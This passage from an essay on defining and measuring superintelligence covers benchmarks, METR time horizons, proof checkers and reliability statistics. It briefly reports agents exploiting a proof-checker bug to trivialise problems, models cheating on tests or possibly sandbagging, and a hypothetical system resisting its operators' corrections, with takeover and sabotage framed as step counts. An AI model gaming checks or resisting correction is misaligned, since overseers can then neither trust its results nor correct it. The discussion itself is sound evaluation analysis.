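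Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs ever better aircraft might be open-ended to an engineering student. But a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

AlphaGo counts as open-ended during training because it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated world, counts for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. A language model trained on a fixed dataset does not count, because an observer who had fully learned the dataset would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues concede that retraining on new data and using context in prompts both weaken this conclusion. For AlphaGo and AdA, the artifacts are successive versions of the agent in training.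 A frozen copy produces no further versions, so whether an agent counts as open-ended can depend on whether "the system" includes its training.

A bigger difficulty is that a system could become too advanced for people to follow, so that it was no longer learnable to them and therefore no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues sensibly treat this as a reason to build systems that keep human observers informed. If superintelligence required learnability, however, a system could stop qualifying because it had become too advanced. Their definition avoids this result by permitting observers other than humans, but people would then have to trust another machine's judgement that the first one was still producing anything worth learning.

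*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) emphasises learning speed. Its target is a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper argues that testing skills one by one is hopeless because there is no end to them, so researchers should try to minimise the time a system needs to adapt.

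Yuan and Chua (2026) argue in *Situation Perception* that reaching superintelligence also requires long-term memory and active learning guided by objectives. This is a claim about how to build a superintelligence, and it could be true even if the definition included neither ability.

The most detailed attempt to include self-improvement is a scale that borrows its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks systems from AAI-0, which follows fixed scripts, to AAI-5, which is superintelligence. The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning and memory. It combines them with a geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A system reaches AAI-5 by meeting six conditions:

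| Condition | What the system has to show |
|---|---|
| Margin over experts | It beats teams of human experts, by a statistically clear margin, in at least 95% of task families |
| Self-improvement | Its returns on extra resources don't diminish in at least 80% of families, and diminish only slightly in the rest |
| Coordination and judgement | It scores at least 0.9 on teamwork between agents and on accurate probabilities, and robots score at least 0.9 on physical action |
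| Economics | It scores at least 0.9 on the amount of good work done per dollar |
| Innovation | It keeps adding tools and revising itself, and the gains vanish when testers remove the additions |
| Overall leap | Its combined score is two fixed steps above the level for full AGI |

The margin over experts is the difference between the system's average quality and the experts', divided by the standard error of that difference. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2. The margin measures how sure testers can be that the system is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the system leads by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so the system passes with the same lead. A system that is barely better than the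 experts can therefore meet a condition that sounds like Good's "far surpass", if the test has enough tasks.

The self-improvement condition concerns how an agent's capability grows as it spends more resources on improving itself. Chojecki stretches the capability scale near the top so that progress there still registers. If the first million dollars of computing raises a system's capability by one unit on this scale, the second million should raise it by at least one more.

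A definition that requires a system to keep improving excludes one that has stopped, however far ahead of humans it is. Suppose two identical systems both outperform every team of experts, and the owner of one forbids it to modify itself. Only the other system could meet the definition, although for now both can do exactly the same things.

Chojecki also proves that a system at AAI-3, nicknamed "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in finite time. The proof assumes, among other things, that every quality below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate, and that the margins over experts do too. Anything that rises this way will eventually cross a fixed line, so the theorem assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute.

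### Coherence

The scale does include one concrete requirement for stability, which Chojecki calls maintenance closure. At AAI-2, a system must keep at least 80% of its original score for seven days while testers change interfaces and software libraries and nobody repairs it. Passing would show that the system can cope with a changing environment for a week, but not that it pursues the same aims from one month to the next or resists manipulation.

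*ASI Redefined* goes furthest in this direction. Alyssa Solen, who describes herself as an independent AI researcher, posted this technical note on the open repository Zenodo in January 2026. Nobody else appears to have tested or adopted it. A search for its title turns up only Solen's own pages and listings of them, and one listing showed a single star and no forks (copies made by other users) for its GitHub repository. The note is still useful here because it states openly what many people seem to mean when they say a superintelligence should be stable.

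Solen (2026), in *ASI-Redefined*, the repository's introduction, defines superintelligence as superior performance by an agent in domains of interest, together with "sustained behavioral coherence". It objects that capability definitions can apply the label to systems that nobody has shown to be stable or safe to operate. Evaluators should therefore check three prerequisites before they look at coherence:

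- **Memory.** The system needs some record that lets evaluators compare its state across contexts. The record can be inside the system or outside it, for example in logs.
- **Identity binding.** Evaluators must be able to trace the behaviour to one continuing entity that hasn't merged with another or drifted into something else.
- **Autonomy.** The system must be able to act towards goals as an agent. Solen left the details of how to measure this to a later version.

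To be coherent in this sense, a system must be stable over time, maintain its performance across contexts, behave consistently under adversarial pressure, and act effectively in the real world.

Solen also grades memory in five levels, M0 to M4, and requires every claim of superintelligence to state the level that evaluators have verified. The abstract does not describe each level, but the rule is clearly meant to limit claims to what the records cover. If the records cover only a month of work on one company's software, an evaluator can claim coherence only for that month and setting. This is a good rule for reporting evidence, whether or not one accepts the definition. The note does not claim that any current system qualifies.

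Coherence can also mean keeping track of commitments and revising them when they contradict each other. Freeman, in *From Computation to Coherence*, argues that genuine intelligence requires this. A system that gave the same wrong answer every day, even after seeing a refutation, would be stable but would fail this requirement. A good test of coherence therefore has to distinguish changes made for good reasons from drift, which is much harder than checking whether two answers match.

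*Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) calls superintelligence a "distinct dynamical stability class". It uses "stability" in yet another sense, to describe patterns of activity inside a network and not conduct.

### Success in practice

OpenAI's charter also requires an AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which makes success outside the laboratory part of the definition. This could mean that the system must be able to outperform people at most such work, or that it must already be doing so. Only the second reading requires a record of actual performance, and Morris and colleagues object to that reading.

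OpenAI hasn't settled the question since. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone and uses the term "superintelligence", but defines neither term.

Chojecki's economic condition is more precise. It divides the number of tasks a system completes per hour at a set quality by the cost per hour, which gives tasks per dollar. But this number depends on prices as well as on the system. If the price of computing doubled, the score would halve before rescaling, and a superintelligence could fall below the threshold without any change in what it can do. Evaluators can hold prices fixed for a comparison, as Chojecki proposes, but the score then reflects assumed prices rather than actual ones.

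As with the charter, it is unclear whether Solen's fourth dimension means an ability or a record of results. The abstract calls it "real-world action capacity", which sounds like an ability, but the repository's introduction refers to outputs that work in practice.

### The argument for requiring more than capability

The concerns of Solen and Aguirre suggest a general argument for behavioural requirements, which has four premises:

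1. People call a system superintelligent in order to predict what it will do in the world.
2. A best performance under test supports such a prediction only if the system would do about as well on other days, in other settings and under pressure.
3. Some systems do superbly under test and much worse elsewhere.
4. A definition should include whatever the predictions people make with the word depend on.

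The first three premises imply that a system's best performance isn't enough to support the predictions. Together with the fourth, they imply that a definition of superintelligence should require steady behaviour.

The first premise is true of most practical uses of the word, although someone might use it only to express admiration for a proof. The second is right for a hospital that wants to hand its wards over to a system, but it is weaker for someone worried about an attack, because a system that can design a pathogen once is dangerous even if it fails on the next ten attempts. The third is hard to deny, given how far scores fell in *ASI-Bench* when the instructions were removed.

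Capability theorists should reject the fourth premise. Predicting whether a car will finish a race requires knowing its speed and its reliability, but nobody concludes that "fast" should mean "fast and reliable". People use a separate word for each property. The same could work for superintelligence, with one term for ability and another for dependability. The best reply is that the public will hear only the term for ability and wrongly assume dependability too. That is a reasonable worry about communication, but a warning next to the term would address it as well as a new definition would.

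Solen's prerequisites of memory and identity need a further premise. Showing that an entity behaved consistently requires a record of its behaviour and some assurance that it was the same entity throughout. These are requirements for evidence, and a system could behave with perfect consistency while nobody kept logs. Memory and identity therefore make more sense as conditions for certifying a superintelligence than as part of its definition.

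### Four hard cases

A machine that answered any question better than every expert, but forgot each question as soon as it had answered, would probably satisfy Bostrom's definition. It would fail OpenAI's because it wouldn't act, and its lack of memory would lower its score on Chojecki's scale towards zero. The engineer K. Eric Drexler similarly notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a translation system could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry while doing nothing but translate text.

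Solen's definition would also exclude the machine, at least at first. But Solen counts external records as memory, so the owner could give the machine memory by attaching a file of past exchanges, and a scaffold that called it in a loop could make it an agent. For a machine this capable, these additions might take an afternoon. A regulator would be unwise to ignore the machine until they were made, so the capability definition seems to handle this case better.

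Drexler's larger proposal is a bundle of separate services. One might design drugs, another might write software, and some would develop new services on request. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but no single agent would be in charge. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" replaces the "general" in AGI, because people hear "AGI" and think of an agent. The services would still supply agents among their products.

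Genewein and colleagues could count the bundle as one superintelligence, since they allow a single ASI to be a collective of many instances. Solen could not easily do so, because the bundle has no continuing individual whose identity an evaluator could trace. The bundle might also be less capable than its parts suggest. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. It calls an AI "supercooperative" if the average output of a firm staffed only by that AI grows without limit as the firm grows. An AI could be supercompetent without being supercooperative. Superhuman scores for individual services are therefore not enough, and evaluators have to test the bundle as a whole.

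The third case is an erratic genius, a system that solves a famous problem one day and gets simple arithmetic wrong the next. Suppose it has a 1% chance of proving a given theorem on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, its chance of at least one success is over 99%. A computer can check each proof using little compute and discard the failures, so the system and the checker together are dependable for mathematics.

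But the checker has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents were working on hard conjectures and one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the agents, although some raised the alarm and tried to stop it. In medicine there is often no checker, and a patient can't receive 500 treatments in the hope that one is right. An erratic system can therefore be superhuman at tasks whose answers are easy to check and useless at other tasks. A definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all tasks would probably exclude such a system even without mentioning stability.

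The last case is a system that pursues a harmful aim with perfect consistency. It could be stable for years, behave the same way in every context and get excellent results. It could even score well on adversarial robustness by resisting its operators' attempts to change its behaviour. It would then satisfy all four of Solen's dimensions. A definition should include such a system, since people need a word for it, but this means that coherence is no evidence of safety.

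Aguirre similarly distinguishes behaving reliably from caring about what people want, and compares a system that is only reliable to an employee who follows every order without any commitment to the organisation. Years of steady behaviour can show that a system is reliable, but not what it would do once nobody could give it orders.

### Escaping the label by being unstable

The main objection to behavioural requirements is that a dangerous system could avoid the label by failing them. If a law applied only to coherent superintelligences, a developer could claim exemption because its system behaved erratically. Solen's prerequisites would create an especially bad incentive, because a developer could keep a system outside the definition by storing no logs and regularly wiping its memory, which would make coherence impossible to verify.

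Supporters can reply that an unstable system isn't dangerous enough to matter, because large projects require many steps in a row to go right. Aguirre notes that a system with 97% reliability at each step would finish a 20-step task only about half the time. A takeover or a long campaign of sabotage would presumably need far more steps, so any system capable of one would have to be stable and therefore fall under the definition.

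This reply has some force against stories in which a chaotic machine outwits the whole world over a long period. But the calculation assumes that one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, and a system that notices its mistakes can try again. Some harms also need only one short success, such as finding a flaw in widely used software. A system might stay coherent for the ten hours an attack takes but not from month to month, so it could do the damage and still fail a requirement for stability over time.

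The reply also weakens the case for a separate requirement. If long tasks can't be done without stability, then a capability definition that includes long tasks already requires it. Genewein and colleagues' definition does this by requiring a system to "reliably" outperform experts who spend ten years on a problem. A separate stability requirement would exclude only systems that can do the tasks without stability, which are the systems the objection is about.

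## What test results can show about capability

A system can have an ability that it isn't using, as a pianist does while cooking dinner. The philosophical account of ability mentioned earlier allows for this, because it requires only that the system would reliably succeed if it tried. Success has to be reliable so that luck doesn't count. A program that prints random digits will sometimes print the right answer to a sum, but that doesn't mean it can add.

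"Trying" can have a purely behavioural meaning, even though it sounds like a claim about a machine's inner life. Suppose someone asks a system for 17 times 6 and it answers 102. If it was multiplying, its answer should change when 17 becomes 18 and stay the same when "times" becomes "multiplied by". If it still answers 102 for 18 times 6, it was probably repeating something it had memorised, and the first answer was right by coincidence.

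A system's success also depends on the conditions, such as the prompt, the tools and how long it may reason. The account therefore says that a system has an ability if there is some set of conditions in which its attempts reliably succeed. Let $p_B$ be the success rate of its attempts in conditions $B$, and let $r$ be the rate that counts as reliable. Then:

$$\text{the system has the ability} \iff \max_B\, p_B \ge r$$

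A test measures $p_B$ under one or a few sets of conditions, and no measured value can exceed the maximum over all conditions. A high score under any conditions therefore shows that the system has the ability, but a low score shows only that it failed under those conditions. Another prompt or scaffold might succeed, and nobody can try them all.

Test results are lower bounds on ability, because better elicitation can raise them. In *ASI-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.86 on the version that gives only a goal and data, and 51.60 when Zhou and colleagues used its highest reasoning setting. A system might also underperform on purpose, although the evaluation nonprofit METR judged this unlikely for OpenAI's GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

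Successes can be misleading too. A system with a 50% chance of success on each task will get at least seven out of ten right about one time in six, so a short test can overstate its success rate. Systems also sometimes cheat, and METR found many cases of GPT-5 doing so. A system that passes by cheating has shown that it can cheat, which may be useful to know, but it hasn't shown the ability the test was meant to measure.

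### How scores and abilities come apart

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

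If scores are lower bounds, the 100% score is the better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. But a scaffold can solve part of a task, in which case the ability belongs to the model and scaffold together. A definition of superintelligence can treat the two as one system if the same scaffold works for everything. But if engineers have to build a new scaffold for each kind of task, some of the generality comes from the engineers. The scores also don't show which model is better at these puzzles, because Fable 5.2 might gain just as much from a setup adapted to it.

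Contamination can make a score too high. If a test's answers appear in the training data, a system may recall them without being able to work them out. Evaluators can keep questions secret or change their details, as in the multiplication example. They can also use unsolved problems, whose answers can't be in the training data.

A test becomes saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish them. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to perfect in eight months. Many tests of superintelligence also contain no tasks beyond human ability. Humans can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so solving them all doesn't show that a system can do anything humans can't.

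A test may also measure something other than the ability it is named after. A mathematics test full of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures the intended ability its construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found widespread problems with how the benchmarks defined abilities, chose tasks and scored results. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

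Without estimates of how much scores vary between runs, readers can't tell a real lead from noise. With full instructions on *ASI-Bench*, GPT-5.5 averaged 57.57 and Kimi K3 averaged 55.79. The lead is under two points, but GPT-5.5's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.74, so those averages aren't enough to rank the two models.

Even a valid and precise test may not show how much better one system is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark might take a far bigger improvement than going from 40% to 50%.

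If Lewis is right, a benchmark score cannot show that a system "greatly exceeds" human performance, as Bostrom's definition requires. The definition by Morris and colleagues is less affected because its top level only requires a system to outperform all humans, by any margin. Lewis's objection also does not rule out testing the requirement of Genewein and colleagues that a superintelligence finish about ten times sooner than a group of experts, since hours can be compared as multiples.

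### Exams and paid work

Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, with known answers. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools and 41.3% on the index at high effort.

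The percentages count different things, so they don't show that the model is nearly twice as good at exams as at work. But the gap is a good reason not to treat either score as a measure of general ability. An exam question usually supplies everything a candidate needs and requires a short answer. A freelance project might require a finished animation or building plan, and one serious flaw could make the client reject it.

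The two tests also differ in what a perfect score would mean. On the exam, it would mean knowing as much as the specialists who wrote the questions, in every field at once, which no human does, while on the index it would mean matching one competent professional on each project. Neither result would show that a system outperforms large groups of experts.

The index also shows why failure should not be treated as proof of inability. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. That score supported the conclusion that the agents of the time did badly at freelance work, but not that AI would need many years to improve. Fable 5.2's remaining failures may also partly reflect poor elicitation, which matters when estimating the model's ability even if it makes little difference to a client who receives a bad product.

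### Measuring ability in human hours

METR measures capability with time horizons, which have a more meaningful unit than exam marks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. The method fits a curve of this form:

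$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled human needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic curve. The headline figure, $h$, is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it fails as often as it succeeds. If $\beta$ were 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about five and a half hours.

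From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

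According to the full title of METR's update, capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models have been outgrowing the tests. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra considered this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Opus 4.6 could complete nearly all the tasks in the test, so it had too few failures to show where its limit was.

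The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) updated the test in January, it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much this mattered. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed of progress is therefore much better established than the level any model has reached, and a definition with a threshold depends on the level.

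The time a task takes a person also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

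Timing more people would help, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass a 2,000-hour working year in under two years, and 100 human attempts at tasks that long would take 200,000 hours.

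Time horizons can measure a system up to the limits of human ability, but not far beyond them, as measuring a superintelligence would require. On some of METR's tasks, every human who tried failed, so METR had to estimate how long a human would need. No such estimate is possible for a task that no human could ever do.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The staff still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain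 hard to establish.

Results from inside AI companies also look weaker than METR's. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50% success rate METR uses, but the tasks are roughly a tenth as long as METR's highest horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

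Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that forecasts based on them are much too aggressive. The comparison does show that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not guarantee that an agent will complete 27-hour projects in an office. It is weaker evidence about ability, because agents inside a company may fail for lack of background that a human colleague would have. Supplying that background is a form of elicitation and might close much of the gap between benchmark and office performance.

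*ASI-Bench* tests judgement while keeping the scoring automatic, which makes it a lot of work to build. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on it, or about 500 hours for each of the 60 projects selected from more than 1,300 candidate ideas. In one project, an agent gets data on how a system changes over space and time and has to predict what happens next. With full guidance, it receives the equation and the procedure for solving it, but with the least guidance it has to find a suitable equation itself.

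Zhou and colleagues conclude from the sharp drop in scores without guidance that AI systems are still far from doing whole research projects on their own. The results support this for the combinations they tested, which had no external tools and predate both GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Each project has a reference solution, so a perfect score would mainly show that a system can match results human researchers already have, and wouldn't show superintelligence despite the benchmark's name.

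### Checking superhuman work

An examiner who marks answers against a key can only recognise performance up to the level of the key. To show that a system outperforms every human, evaluators need a check that works even when no human could have done the task. Mathematics has such a check in proof checkers like Lean, programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, however capable its author is.

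Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture and had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large grids of numbers. Genewein and colleagues also list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

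Famous open problems are unusually good evidence of capability because human experts have already tried to solve them. Researchers failed to prove VP ≠ VNP in more than forty years, so an evaluator doesn't have to recruit experts or guess what they would have achieved. A single test is unlikely to come much closer to comparing a machine with a whole research field, although probably far fewer than tens of thousands of people worked on the problem.

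A proof shows that a system can solve one problem, and laboratories naturally publicise the problems their systems solve. P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture were still open in late November, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. To estimate how reliably a system solves open problems, evaluators would need to choose the problems in advance and count the failures too.

A proof checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The checker itself needs testing too, since agents exploited a bug in one in an earlier case. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills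 Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. Judging the machine's ability requires knowing how much the proof builds on that work, because that part of the achievement isn't the machine's.

Games are even easier to check. Nobody has to understand AlphaZero's moves to see that it won. Software can be checked less completely. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs can reveal mistakes, but only for the inputs tested. Security flaws are simpler to confirm, because a working attack proves the flaw exists.

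A forecast can be checked once the event has happened or failed to happen, but showing a small advantage takes many forecasts. Suppose a system gets 75% of yes-or-no forecasts right and the best humans get 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the lead reaches two standard errors only after about 640 questions. That is manageable for questions about next month, but for questions about the next thirty years, the results would come too late to be useful.

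Strategy, public policy and long-range judgement usually have no such check. If a government follows a machine's advice on pensions, the results may take decades to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened under another policy. Experts could assess the advice instead, but they may mark down answers that are better than their own.

Scoring machines by how often they agree with experts can rank a worse machine above a better one. Suppose an expert panel answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no policy questions correctly, and a machine answers 90% correctly, with mistakes independent of the panel's. The machine agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of the questions. A second machine that copies the panel's answers is correct on only 80% of the questions but scores 100% on agreement.

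Experts can judge a machine's policy advice better if they read its reasons, since people often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Evaluators can also check whether the machine's answers are consistent with each other. But a persuasive argument can be wrong, and so can a consistent set of answers. We should therefore expect the evidence for superhuman policy advice to stay much weaker than the evidence for superhuman mathematics, even if a machine is equally good at both.

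There is also reason to expect machines to be better at tasks that are easy to mark than at tasks that are hard to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by rewarding correct ones. Training therefore works best in the fields with the best tests. An evaluator who tests only what is easy to mark will probably overestimate how well machines do at the rest.

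### The argument that no general test can exist

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

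The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose somebody had a perfect superintelligence detector and combined a superintelligent program S with any other program P to make a new program Q. Q runs P first and, if P finishes, then behaves exactly like S.

Suppose a program Q first runs another program P, and acts as a superintelligence only once P finishes. If P finishes, Q is superintelligent. If P runs forever, Q never does anything else, so it isn't. A perfect detector of superintelligence could therefore be used to determine whether any program P finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no perfect detector can exist.

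*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues, however, that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable. The theorem doesn't cover speed, for example, because it concerns what a program computes and not how long it takes. The construction above also fails if there is a deadline. If Q has a year to complete a fixed set of tasks, evaluators can run it for a year and see whether it completes them.

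Even without a deadline, the argument rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. Programmers have still proved that many particular programs finish, despite Turing's result, and an evaluator usually has only one product to test. Cost and the lack of outside checks are much bigger obstacles.

### What "virtually all domains" would take to verify

To test whether a system is superhuman in virtually all domains, evaluators would first have to agree on a list of domains. They could then test a random sample. If a system is superhuman in only 95% of the domains on a long list, its chance of passing in all of 59 randomly chosen ones is just under 5%. Passing in all 59 would therefore be decent evidence that the system is superhuman in more than 95% of the listed domains. Equally strong evidence for more than 99% would require passing in about 299 domains without a failure.

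Each domain needs its own comparison with humans. At the rate in the LessWrong post, 50 tasks of 32 hours in each of 59 domains would require almost 190,000 hours of human work and cost around $60 million. A large AI company could afford this, but the result would cover only tasks that take less than a week. The price is also for ordinary specialists, while most definitions compare the system with the best humans.

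Testing a system against the bar that Genewein and colleagues set would cost far more than any such budget. Employing 20,000 experts for ten years would cost $20 billion for a single problem, even at $100,000 per expert per year. Nobody will run that experiment, let alone with 2010 technology. Evaluators would have to rely on open problems that whole fields have already attempted, and many domains, such as poetry, have no clear equivalent.

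More money wouldn't solve the problem in domains without an outside check. Anyone making a claim about virtually all domains would have to extrapolate from those evaluators can check to those they can't, which is risky if developers have trained the system heavily on the checkable ones. Success in domains that evaluators can check but developers haven't targeted would be better evidence, because it is more likely to carry over to other domains. So far there is little evidence of this kind. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark whose setup hasn't been a focus of recent training, but it had too little earlier data to be confident there was none.

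## Measuring stability and consistency

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform experts "reliably", and Solen requires one to be stable and consistent. To test either requirement, evaluators have to decide what should stay the same, and there are at least four possibilities.

Suppose a machine decides loan applications for a bank. Its decisions are repeatable if it sees the same application ten times and approves it every time. It answers equivalent questions the same way if it still approves the application after someone rewords it. It is consistent across contexts if it applies the same standard in every branch, and consistent under pressure if it applies that standard to applicants who plead or threaten. It pursues a single stable aim if all its decisions serve one goal, such as limiting the bank's losses.

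Each property needs its own test, because a machine can have some of them and lack the others. A machine that approved every application would give the same answer every time, despite rewording or threats, but it wouldn't be limiting the bank's losses. A machine that always tried to limit losses could still make occasional arithmetic mistakes, and so approve an application on Monday and reject it on Tuesday.

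### Succeeding once or every time

Researchers use two scores for repeated attempts at a task. The score pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

If a system has a 90% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is nearly 100%, but its chance of succeeding on all eight (pass^8) is only 43%. Pass@k is the right score when someone can spot and discard the failures. A mathematician with a sound proof checker can do this, and needs only one good proof. An airline whose agent handles eight refunds needs all eight to be correct, so pass^k is the right score there.

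A system's average success rate doesn't determine its pass@5 or pass^5, because some tasks may be harder for it than others. Suppose two systems each succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. The other has a 60% chance on every task, which gives it a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. An employer could rely on the first system for the tasks it always solves, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

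### Small errors in long tasks

As Aguirre's 20-step example showed, small errors add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of going right, and any mistake ends the task, the chance of finishing is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. To finish the 100-step task 90% of the time, a system would need a 99.9% chance of getting each step right.

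These figures assume that mistakes are independent and permanent, but often they are neither. An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the bug loses only a little time. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, permanent mistakes fall from 1% of steps to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

Mistakes may also cluster. If a system gets every step right on 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong on the other, it averages 99% of steps right and finishes 99% of the tasks, more than it would if the same number of mistakes were spread across tasks. Within a task, however, one mistake can lead to others, for example when an agent misreads the instructions at the start and builds on the misreading.

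AI systems already complete long tasks, which suggests that few of their mistakes ruin the whole task. The best public models succeed half the time on METR's tasks of about 27 hours. If such a task took 1,000 steps, only about 0.07% of the steps could contain a mistake that ruins it. But mistakes are easier to repair in software than in many other fields, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that has sent a payment or given a patient a drug may not be able to undo the action.

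### How reliable agents have been

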